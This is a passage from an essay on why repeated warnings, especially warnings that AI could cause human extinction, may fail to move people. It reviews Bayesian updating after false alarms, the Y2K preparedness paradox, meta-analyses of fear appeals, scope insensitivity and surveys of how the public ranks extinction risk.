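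If the boy had said "50%" each time, the probability of ten quiet days would have been 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the listener would be right to stop believing him. The next table shows the listener's remaining belief in him in other cases, starting from a belief of 50%.

| Warnings without a wolf | He said 5% each time | He said 20% each time | He said 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 44% | 33% |
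| 2 | 47% | 39% | 20% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 26% | 1% | about one in a million |

In the parable, two quiet days should have lowered the villagers' belief from 50% to 47%. But exaggeration gives people good reason to ignore a real danger. If the boy had exaggerated a 5% danger to 50% to make sure the villagers came, it would soon have been reasonable for them to disbelieve him, even though the wolf was real.

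The false alarm ratio is a misleading measure of someone who warns of unlikely dangers and states their probability accurately. If the boy who cried wolf always said there was a 5% chance of a wolf, and was perfectly calibrated, his false alarm ratio would be 95%, which is higher than that of American tornado warnings. Mackie similarly points out that nobody thinks buying fire insurance was a mistake because the house did not burn down. The comparison works only if the warner was honest about the uncertainty from the start.

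The villagers also made an earlier mistake, which was to hear "there is a wolf" when the boy had said "5%". If newspapers drop the number, a careful speaker may get a reputation for false alarms. A reader's comment under the post blames the boy as well. If he means only that a wolf might come on any evening, the villagers have no reason to run out now. If he raises the alarm at every rustle, they may come to ignore him as people ignore car alarms.

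Villagers might stay in bed even if they believe the boy. A commenter on the essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a warning, and neighbours for whom it is only ten times as bad. At a 5% chance of a wolf, the neighbours have too little at stake to justify getting up. The boy might then wrongly conclude that they no longer believe him.

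### A record that can contain only misses

People who warn of human extinction can never point to a past warning that proved correct, because nobody would be alive afterward. Tornado forecasters with a false alarm ratio of 75% can still point to the quarter of their warnings that were correct.

Survival is still some evidence against the warnings. If someone had announced an even chance of extinction every year for ten years, we would have very little reason to believe them by now. Some philosophers think we can't learn anything about the risk from our survival, because nobody could have observed extinction. On their view, the listener in the example above should stay at 50% instead of falling to 37%. Neither view supports the common argument that the warnings must be wrong because we are still here.

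Listeners can also mistakenly count the same warning many times. The ten shouts in the example were about ten separate occasions. But if ten scientists each say there is a 5% chance of extinction this century, they are all making the same claim about the same century, and a decade without extinction tests only a small part of it. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, a listener who was 50% confident in the claim at the start of that decade should be about 49.9% confident at the end. Someone who has read a hundred headlines about the claim may feel as though it has failed a hundred times.

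Some predictions really have failed. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* describes one. Iben Browning, a business consultant who had worked as a climatologist, gave even odds that a large earthquake would strike the New Madrid seismic zone on that date, based on a theory about the moon's pull and the tides. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, and the day passed quietly. One quiet day doesn't refute a claim of 50%. A listener who began with even odds that Browning's theory was right should still have given it one in three. But the seismologists had good reason to start far lower, and the prediction covered only that date, so it gave people nothing to wait for afterward.

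A warning that AI systems able to outwit their developers could kill everyone is about systems nobody has built yet, so the harmlessness of a weaker system doesn't refute it. But someone who said that a particular model would cause a catastrophe within a year of its release was wrong if it didn't, and should say so. Speakers can abuse this distinction by never saying what their warning applies to, so that nothing can prove it wrong. If they name the abilities that worry them and some signs that should appear beforehand, the public can check the warning while there is still time.

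Earlier false alarms can also distract people from a risk that builds up over time. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander admits that repeated claims that an elderly American president had dementia lulled him in this way. At that age, the chance of developing dementia is about 4% a year. Someone who correctly dismissed the claims and then paid no attention for two years would have missed a chance of about 8% that the president had since developed it.

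### Warnings that people heeded

A warning can also seem false because it worked. If people take a danger seriously and prevent it, the result looks the same as if there had been no danger. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the Y2K computer bug.

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that payments, power supplies and other essential systems could fail. Governments and companies spent years and enormous sums finding and repairing the faulty code. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered faults but no disaster, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm.

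The sceptics had a serious argument. Some countries and many small businesses had done far less to prepare, yet they also had few problems. If the repairs had prevented disaster, those that prepared less should have suffered.

Defenders of the repairs answer that the unprepared often depended less on computers, and that many of them used software its makers had already fixed for everyone. They add that some unrepaired systems had failed when engineers set their clocks forward. These tests are good evidence that the fault was real, but they do not show that every repair was worth the money, or that failures would have spread between systems until whole countries stopped working. The warnings could have been right about the fault and still have overstated its likely consequences.

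The hole in the ozone layer has caused less argument of this kind. In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo lists it as a case where the warning was true and countries averted disaster by cooperating. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible after scientists had measured the damage, so it was harder to claim afterwards that nothing had been wrong.

If safety work prevents an AI catastrophe, the public will see another failed prediction of doom. People who fix a dangerous fault can make that less likely by publishing their findings before they repair it, along with tests that show the harm it could have caused. They should also say which of their fears turned out to be unfounded, because otherwise the public cannot tell a prevented disaster from one that was never going to happen.

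## Does frightening people make them act?

People can hear a warning for the first time, believe it and still do nothing. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s through fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. A typical fear appeal also recommends an action, as when a leaflet describes lung cancer and urges smokers to quit.

Most experiments suggest that fear doesn't backfire on average, though campaigners often hear that it does. But most of these experiments concern dangers that people can avoid on their own, by getting vaccinated or wearing sunscreen, and nobody can avoid human extinction that way.

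### Controlling the danger or the fear

The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Earlier theories explained why frightening messages often worked, but not why some failed or made matters worse.

According to the model, people who receive a frightening message first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they pay no further attention. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. Testing is cheap and the problem is fairly easy to fix, but the American public did little, partly because people assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

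If the threat seems serious, people then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will put it on, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help is still afraid, and may respond by deciding not to think about skin cancer, denying the danger, or resenting the message as manipulation. Witte calls this fear control.

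The model implies that a message can become too frightening. People with moderate confidence in a remedy become more willing to act as the threat grows, until the danger seems too great for the remedy and they begin to manage their fear instead. People with great confidence in the remedy never reach that point, and people with no confidence reach it immediately.

A campaigner can't tell from inaction alone whether people are unmoved or too frightened to act. Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, point out that earlier theories put both groups into a single "no response" category. Describing the danger more vividly might help unmoved people to act, but it would push frightened people further into denial.

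After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation.

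The evidence for the model is mixed. By 2012, none of its twelve propositions had unequivocal support, and researchers had not explicitly tested a few of them. Ferrara and colleagues report that in a 2000 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) by Witte and Mike Allen, a simpler model fitted the data better. In that model, threat and efficacy each make a message more persuasive whatever the level of the other, so a frightening message would be somewhat persuasive even if it offered no remedy. But Witte and Allen also found that stronger fear appeals produced more defensive responses, especially when the message contained little about efficacy.

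### The average effect of a frightening message

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest meta-analysis, covering 248 independent samples with 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and the other received a less frightening one or none. The experimenters then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

On average, the more frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. This means the average person who received it would be further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if fear made no difference. The effect varied with the kind of message.

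| What the message did | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Said that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 |
| Recommended a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Recommended a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 |
| Stressed the severity of the harm and the listener's own risk | 0.39 |
| Stressed only the severity | 0.23 |
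| Stressed neither | 0.12 |

Warnings about extinction tend to stress severity. In these experiments, messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Adding more fear to an already frightening message did not help. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate fear, the difference was close to zero (−0.05), although the margin of error was wide. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear has a maximum useful level, beyond which adding more neither helps nor harms. Averages could still hide a critical point that differs from person to person. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) mentions recent studies of changes within the same person, which found that persuasion rose with fear only up to a point.

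Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, though some individual experiments had negative results. In a 1974 experiment, for example, frightening messages about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66), while those about marijuana had almost none on people who didn't use it (−0.05) and a slightly negative one on people who did (−0.17). This may be because people could check the claims about marijuana against what they already knew.

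The experiments have other limits as a guide for campaigners. More than half the samples consisted of university students, and most experimenters measured the effect on the same day. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of whether people felt afraid, so the results are better evidence about the effects of frightening messages than about the effects of fear itself. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both meta-analyses, recommended against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She thought training people in the skills they need to change their behaviour would work better in most contexts.

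### Why reviewers disagree

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, are more sceptical that fear works. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and only six qualified. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (0.71). They advise using threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) later argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only in specific, rare circumstances.

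The smoking researchers Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) objected in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting* that recent studies had shown that pictorial warnings do reduce smoking. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, Malouff (2018) says the sceptics' case rests mainly on a lack of convincing experiments in which fear worked on people without high self-efficacy. That is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that fear fails with such people.

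The two sides also measure different outcomes. Many researchers measure only attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. The review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw one without.

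Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.21 for messages that didn't mention efficacy, and this is the hardest result to reconcile with the sceptics' position. But a message can leave out the remedy because everyone already knows it. Smokers, for example, know that quitting lowers their risk of lung cancer. In Witte's model, people who receive no information about efficacy fall back on what they already believe. Much of the 0.21 may therefore come from audiences who knew what to do. If so, we shouldn't expect the same effect for a danger with no familiar remedy.

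Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds of efficacy in a newer meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. They counted only intentions and behaviour, and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.31. The effect was 0.35 when the message stated that the recommended action worked and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no significant difference.

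Only one experiment in their collection varied the two kinds of information independently, so it is too early to conclude that self-efficacy is unimportant. They also summarise an earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues (2014), which looked at what people came to believe instead of what the messages said. Interventions that raised both self-efficacy and response efficacy had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for those that raised only response efficacy. People may need to believe that they can act, even if telling them so does little to convince them.

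In 19 of the comparisons Bigsby and Albarracín examined, everyone received a frightening message and only the information about efficacy differed. Positive information about efficacy had an effect of 0.79. This probably exaggerates its value, since some comparison messages told people that the action was difficult or ineffective. Still, it is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found, and more than twice the average effect of making a message more frightening. The reviewers disagree about fear, but their results show that people respond much better to a frightening message if they are also told about an action that works.

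### Gloom and hope about the climate

Sunscreen protects the person who wears it, while a household that cuts its emissions does almost nothing to protect itself from climate change. Climate messages are therefore a closer parallel to extinction warnings than most health messages are. This lack of personal protection may also make people harder to persuade. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 in 11 comparisons about the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 in 13 samples about the environment or society, but they also counted attitudes.

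In *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole studied how people in Britain reacted to images of climate change. Pictures of disaster attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but also made people feel that it was remote and that they could do little about it. Images connected to everyday life left people feeling more able to act. This fits Witte's model well, although it shows only how people felt about the images, not what they did afterwards.

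Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire messages could weaken belief in global warming. They gave people articles that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Those who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical after reading the dire version, perhaps because a catastrophe that strikes innocent people contradicts that belief. The samples were small, and the result applies to people who hold that belief. Because only the hopeful article offered solutions, the experiment also can't show whether the dire message or the lack of solutions made readers more sceptical.

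Hopeful messages can also fail to make people act. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) found that good news about progress on carbon emissions made people less worried, which in turn made them less motivated to help. Telling people that others are already solving the problem gives them a reason to relax, which is different from telling them that a remedy works.

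In the broadest test, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tried eleven interventions in 63 countries. One of them, a gloomy text about the consequences of climate change, did more than any other to make people willing to share climate information on social media. But people who read it put less effort into a tedious exercise that paid for planting trees.

None of the eleven interventions increased effort on the tree-planting exercise, and several reduced it, so gloom may not be especially discouraging. People who had just worked through an intervention may have had less patience for a dull task. It matters more for campaigners that the gloomy text increased sharing, which takes only a click, but reduced the work people did. Anyone who judged the text by its shares would think it had succeeded.

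Stronger words seem to achieve even less. In *Upping the ante?*, Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart (2021) varied whether news stories referred to "climate change", a "climate crisis" or a "climate emergency". They found no effect on readers' engagement with the issue, and readers considered the stories slightly less credible when they used "emergency" instead of "change". A word such as "emergency" may still be accurate, and a speaker may have good reason to use it, but it probably won't rouse people who were unmoved by the ordinary term.

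### Does mentioning death make people stop listening?

A warning of human extinction is also a warning that the listener will die. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause people anxiety, which they defend against by pushing the thought away, clinging to their culture's view of the world and protecting their self-esteem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply the theory to warnings about AI. They argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention but will trigger these defences, and most people will dismiss it.

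In one of the theory's classic experiments, Americans wrote about their own death or about watching television. Those who wrote about death then more strongly preferred an essay praising the United States to one criticising it. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment at more than a dozen laboratories and could not reproduce the result, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited too few people, and reported that the effect appeared in part of the data when they excluded those laboratories.

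The failure is a reason to be less confident in the theory, but preferring patriotic essays is very different from responding to a warning. The meta-analysis of fear appeals by Tannenbaum and colleagues offers a more direct test, because 89 of its samples received messages that explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that such messages work better after a delay, once people have stopped pushing the thought of death away. It also predicts that they work worse than other messages when they ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as a suntan. The meta-analysis supported neither prediction.

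Some of the results weakly support the theory. When experimenters measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. The margins of error barely overlap, so the difference may be real, but the messages about death may have had less effect because they dealt with harder subjects. When the outcome was measured more than two weeks later, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46, a difference well within the margin of error.

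The only negative average effect (−0.11) came from messages that mentioned death and also threatened people's self-esteem, and it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the effect is real, it would matter most for audiences who take pride in what the warning asks them to stop, such as engineers who build AI systems. For most other audiences, these experiments give little reason to think that mentioning death is enough to make a warning fail.

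### When the only remedy is political

A more serious problem is that people can't protect themselves individually from human extinction. Ordinary people can act only through politics, for example by voting, writing to a legislator, giving money to a campaign or joining a protest.

Witte's model is pessimistic about such dangers. She suggests that fallout from nuclear weapons is among the hazards that people find very threatening and feel unable to control, so she would expect most of them to control their fear rather than the danger. One of her examples of fear control is angry protest by people who live next to a nuclear reactor. But if the protesters get the reactor closed, they have controlled the danger. The model fits individual health decisions better than politics, where protest may be what a speaker wants.

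Political efficacy also requires more beliefs than personal efficacy does. To use sunscreen, people need only believe that it works and that they can put it on. To support a campaign for a law on AI, they may need to believe that their help would strengthen the campaign, that the campaign could get the law passed and that the law would reduce the danger. Doubt about any of these can be enough to stop them. Someone who thinks an international treaty would work but that governments will never agree to one needs evidence that governments have reached such agreements before. Someone who expects governments to agree but companies to cheat needs to know how inspectors would catch violations.

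Some researchers have extended the model to collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed by acting together. Ferrara and colleagues describe a project in Namibia in which researchers interviewed 400 people living near a mission hospital to learn what made people willing to shelter orphans and people with HIV. Such help can depend on the rest of the community as well as on the person offering it. Collective efficacy seems to fit political action better than self-efficacy does, because most people know they can sign a petition but may doubt that it will change anything.

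People who fear a danger they can't protect themselves from don't always end up denying it. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that mobilised the public, even though viewers could do little to protect themselves from such a war. They attribute the film's success partly to living memories of the Second World War, which made burning cities easy to imagine. Another possible reason is that the peace movement of the time had a simple demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear arsenals.

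The experiments suggest that a warning should ask for one specific action, since fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action instead of a repeated one. For example, a warning could ask people to write to their legislator before the vote on a particular bill, which is done once, like getting vaccinated, rather than repeatedly, like exercising. This suggestion extrapolates from health research and relies on comparisons between different studies. But a specific request also makes it easier to explain what the action could achieve.

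Bigsby and Albarracín advise communicators always to say that the recommended action works. That is easy to say honestly about a tetanus vaccine, but nobody knows of an action that would reliably prevent extinction from AI. Promising that a petition will save humanity would be as much of an overstatement as inflating the danger. Admitting a remedy's limits may not weaken a message much. In 17 comparisons, messages that cast doubt on the recommended action had an average effect of 0.23, about the same as messages that did not discuss whether the action worked. A speaker can probably admit that compulsory testing would catch some dangerous AI systems and miss others, and still influence the audience.

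## Why does the prospect of extinction move people less than its scale suggests?

People may respond weakly to a warning of extinction even the first time they hear one, perhaps because extinction has no precedent and involves more deaths than anyone can picture. In that case, earlier warnings aren't to blame, and campaigners can't fix the problem by giving fewer or more careful warnings.

A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, as many as if everyone in 400 cities of a million people were certain to die. Few people who read "5%" feel as though they have been told of a loss that large.

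### Large numbers and weak feelings

People's concern often grows much more slowly than the problem, or doesn't grow at all. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich, people who saw photographs of pandas gave about as much to save one as to save four.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same thing in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely a risk that could kill everyone on Earth this century would have to be before reducing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group first considered a risk to a single city of a million people, and their median answer for the whole world was 9.5%. Thinking about a city first would give people no reason to answer differently if they had already taken the number of deaths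 into account.

"Psychic numbing" is the stronger claim that people can feel less as the number of victims rises. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced the term in the 1960s after interviewing survivors of Hiroshima. Many had seen clearly what was happening around them but had very quickly stopped feeling anything, which Lifton thought protected them from being overwhelmed. He later applied the idea to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion and who coped with the threat of one by shutting off their feelings about it.

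Slovic, in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, uses "psychic numbing" to describe how caring people who will go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent to that same person as one of many victims. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested how few victims it takes for this to begin. They told 208 Swedish students about a seven-year-old girl facing severe hunger, a nine-year-old boy in the same position, or both children. Students who read about one child said they would give 37.7 kronor on average, while those who read about both said 26.3. When another 168 students could give away money they had just earned, the averages were 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for both.

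The students felt better about giving to one child than to two, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in gifts. But the gap in real gifts was small, and it is statistically significant only if one rules out in advance that two children might have received more. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) did not find that appeals about one victim work better than appeals about many.

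One case from outside the laboratory is also hard to interpret. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* describes the photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who drowned in September 2015. Daily gifts to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees then rose 55-fold. When 700 refugees drowned the following May, the news media paid much less attention. This may show that 700 deaths move people less than one, but it may equally show that months of similar news had desensitised the public.

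The donation studies concern pity for strangers, but extinction would also kill the listener and everyone the listener loves. Numbness to large numbers could explain why people feel little more about eight billion deaths than about eight million, but not why they don't fear for themselves. Lifton's version, in which people shut off their feelings about a threat to their own lives, would explain that better, but the donation studies don't test it.

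### Is killing everyone much worse than killing most people?

Many people who work on extinction risk think extinction would be far worse than any catastrophe that left survivors, because it would also destroy humanity's future. To find out whether the public agrees, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst:

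- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 100% of the world's population

Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

In deaths alone, the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people is four times as large as the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. But the survivors of the catastrophe could rebuild, and Parfit thought the second difference was greater because only extinction would end the human future. Schubert and colleagues say that people who share this judgement find extinction "uniquely bad".

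Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans did. The researchers gave other randomly chosen groups different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
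| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but any survivors go on to a very good future | 77% | 67% |

The researchers chose zebras and sterility because they expected these cases to make people think less about immediate suffering. More people did find extinction uniquely bad in these cases, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. The reminder was that humanity could recover from losing most of its members and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last version, humanity either avoided a catastrophe or recovered from one, then lived for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or sadness.

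Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. However, the prompt in the study was a strong hint, and some participants may simply have given the answer it seemed to call for. Caring mainly about people who are alive now is also not necessarily a mistake. The researchers suspect that more people would find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it carefully, because participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view. That correlation is suggestive, but people who do well on such tests may differ in many other ways.

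The researchers also put the question to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. This judgement may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have learned it from others working on it. Either way, they are unusual, and when one of them stresses the loss of future generations in a talk, that reason may move the speaker more than the audience.

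Yet everyone who chose the first difference had also ranked extinction as the worst outcome. They have reason to fear a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity almost as much as extinction, but no reason to be calm about either. In the same researchers' separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% considered extinction bad, and respondents felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (an average of 6.0 out of 7). These moral views may explain why a warning of extinction moves people little more than a warning of a terrible war, but not why it would move them less than a warning about hospital waiting lists.

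### Nothing to compare it with

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can think of an example of human extinction, so it may seem less likely than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues give two more reasons why extinction from AI may seem unreal.

One reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on, without realising that the last square will need about nine billion billion grains. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person an hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After a year it can do four-hour tasks. Someone who expects the same gain of three hours every year will predict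 16-hour tasks after five years, but by then the system can do tasks of 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people underestimated exponential growth. They argue that this bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. This is plausible, but they don't test whether people who understand exponential growth worry more about AI. A sceptic may also understand the arithmetic but doubt that the growth will continue. And the bias would mostly affect how soon people expect the danger to arrive. It can't explain a muted response to nuclear war or an asteroid, since neither threat depends on exponential growth.

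The other reason is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better if they relate it to themselves. Few people can connect a takeover by superintelligent machines with anything in their own lives, but any parent can imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches about regulating AI rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

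The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Research on the self-reference effect concerns memory, and people can forget a warning they believed, or remember one and do nothing. The searches fit the explanation, but the newspapers were also reporting deaths that had already happened, which readers could find alarming without accepting a forecast.

### Waiting for someone else to move

People also look to others to decide whether a danger is real. In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, 75% of students who sat alone reported the smoke. When three unsuspecting students filled in a questionnaire together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, even though it became thick enough to make them cough. If each had been as likely to report it as a student sitting alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

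Students who had stayed put later said they hadn't thought the smoke came from a fire. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Other researchers have found similar effects when a stranger needs help. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. But according to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where company can make people more likely to step in. This is probably because people don't need to see how others react to recognise a violent attack. Extinction risk is more like the smoke, because its signs are ambiguous and most other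 people seem calm.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, applied the experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that such a system could destroy humanity, thinks the students held back mainly for fear of looking foolish. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false, but people will leave a building when it rings. Yudkowsky thinks they leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

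Yudkowsky argues that no event will do the same for AGI, because people will always be able to explain a sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mostly that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he made a powered flight two years later. Sceptical AI researchers implied that they would worry once they could see how to build AGI, or once an AI system seemed impressively smart in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late to be useful.

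Chatbots have since become fluent enough to impress many people, and people still disagree about what that means. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that any sign will be open to dispute, though not the further claim that people need an undisputed sign before they will act.

Grace (2021) disputes that further claim in *Beyond fire alarms*. Fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and people sitting with indifferent actors still stayed in the room. Grace suspects that when people do leave, it is often because someone in authority expects them to or because they can't stand the noise.

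More commonly, concern builds in conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each person who shows concern makes it less embarrassing for the next to do so. Grace cites scientists who worried in the 1970s about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They began as a small group and met opposition from colleagues throughout, but their concern led to an international conference on the risks. Concern about the ozone layer also seems to have grown without a single decisive alarm.

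Grace also doubts that the embarrassment is specifically about fear. It can be just as hard to wear a cape in public, or to be the only person in a room who gets up when banknotes start falling outside the window. If people are simply reluctant to stand out, they may find it easier to act when they have company or can point to something other than their own judgement, such as a survey of experts.

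Grace's examples are good evidence that societies can respond to a danger without an alarm, but weaker evidence that they will respond in time, as Grace partly concedes. The examples are also unlikely to include dangers that people never discussed. But if Grace is right, a warning can do some good even if it contains no new evidence. When a respected scientist who had been silent expresses concern about extinction, others can do so at less risk to their reputations, whereas a campaigner's hundredth warning does not have this effect.

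### Too little belief or too low a priority?

Some of these causes, such as the lack of examples and a poor grasp of exponential growth, probably make extinction seem unlikely. Being around others can have the same effect if people take their neighbours' calm as evidence of safety, which is how Latané and Darley were inclined to explain their results. Other causes could weaken people's response without changing their estimate of the risk. Someone who is numb to large numbers, or afraid of looking foolish, can put the risk at 5% and carry on as usual. Someone who cares mainly about immediate deaths can accept the same estimate but treat extinction as just one of several terrible possibilities when choosing which problems to prioritise.

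Coleman and colleagues found more evidence that people give preventing extinction a low priority than that they underestimate its probability. In their American surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, close to the 6% that 80 experts had given. In China it was 15%. Yet the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Among the Americans who answered a question about whether humanity could reduce the risk, 92% thought it could do so at least slightly, so few of them were fatalists.

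When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But participants were sharply divided. Their rankings of extinction were more spread out than random placement would produce, so many must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom. The wording of the question also matters. In an earlier survey that did not mention other issues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority.

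The researchers tried twice to change people's priorities. When they compared the world with a city of a million people, participants said a lower probability of extinction would justify making it the top priority, but still ranked it no higher against other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. The lesson also left their priorities unchanged. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not had the lesson.

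Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Alternatively, people's estimates of the risk may mean little, since a short lesson that contained no new information about the risk more than halved them. When participants in an older study were asked when humanity would die out, only 3% gave a time within 100 years. Someone who answers "5%" in a survey may be expressing a vague sense that extinction could happen, and may never have considered what a 5% chance would mean for their own children.

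Participants may also have had good reasons for their rankings. They may have thought that people who are ill or poor today have a stronger claim to help, or doubted that anyone knows how to spend money well on preventing extinction. On average they rated governments' ability to reduce the risk at 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens' ability at 3.0. Further proof that extinction is possible would not be enough for people who hold these views. They would also need to hear what a government could do about the risk and how they could influence that government.

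## Have people stopped responding to warnings that AI could cause extinction?

Prominent people have warned since 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Since then, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times, in the same words, how concerned they are about it. If the warnings had desensitised the public, concern should have fallen as the warnings accumulated. It did fall until late 2024, but by spring 2026 it was back where it had started, and other pollsters found widespread concern that September. But few Americans counted AI among the issues that mattered most to them.

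### The main warnings

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
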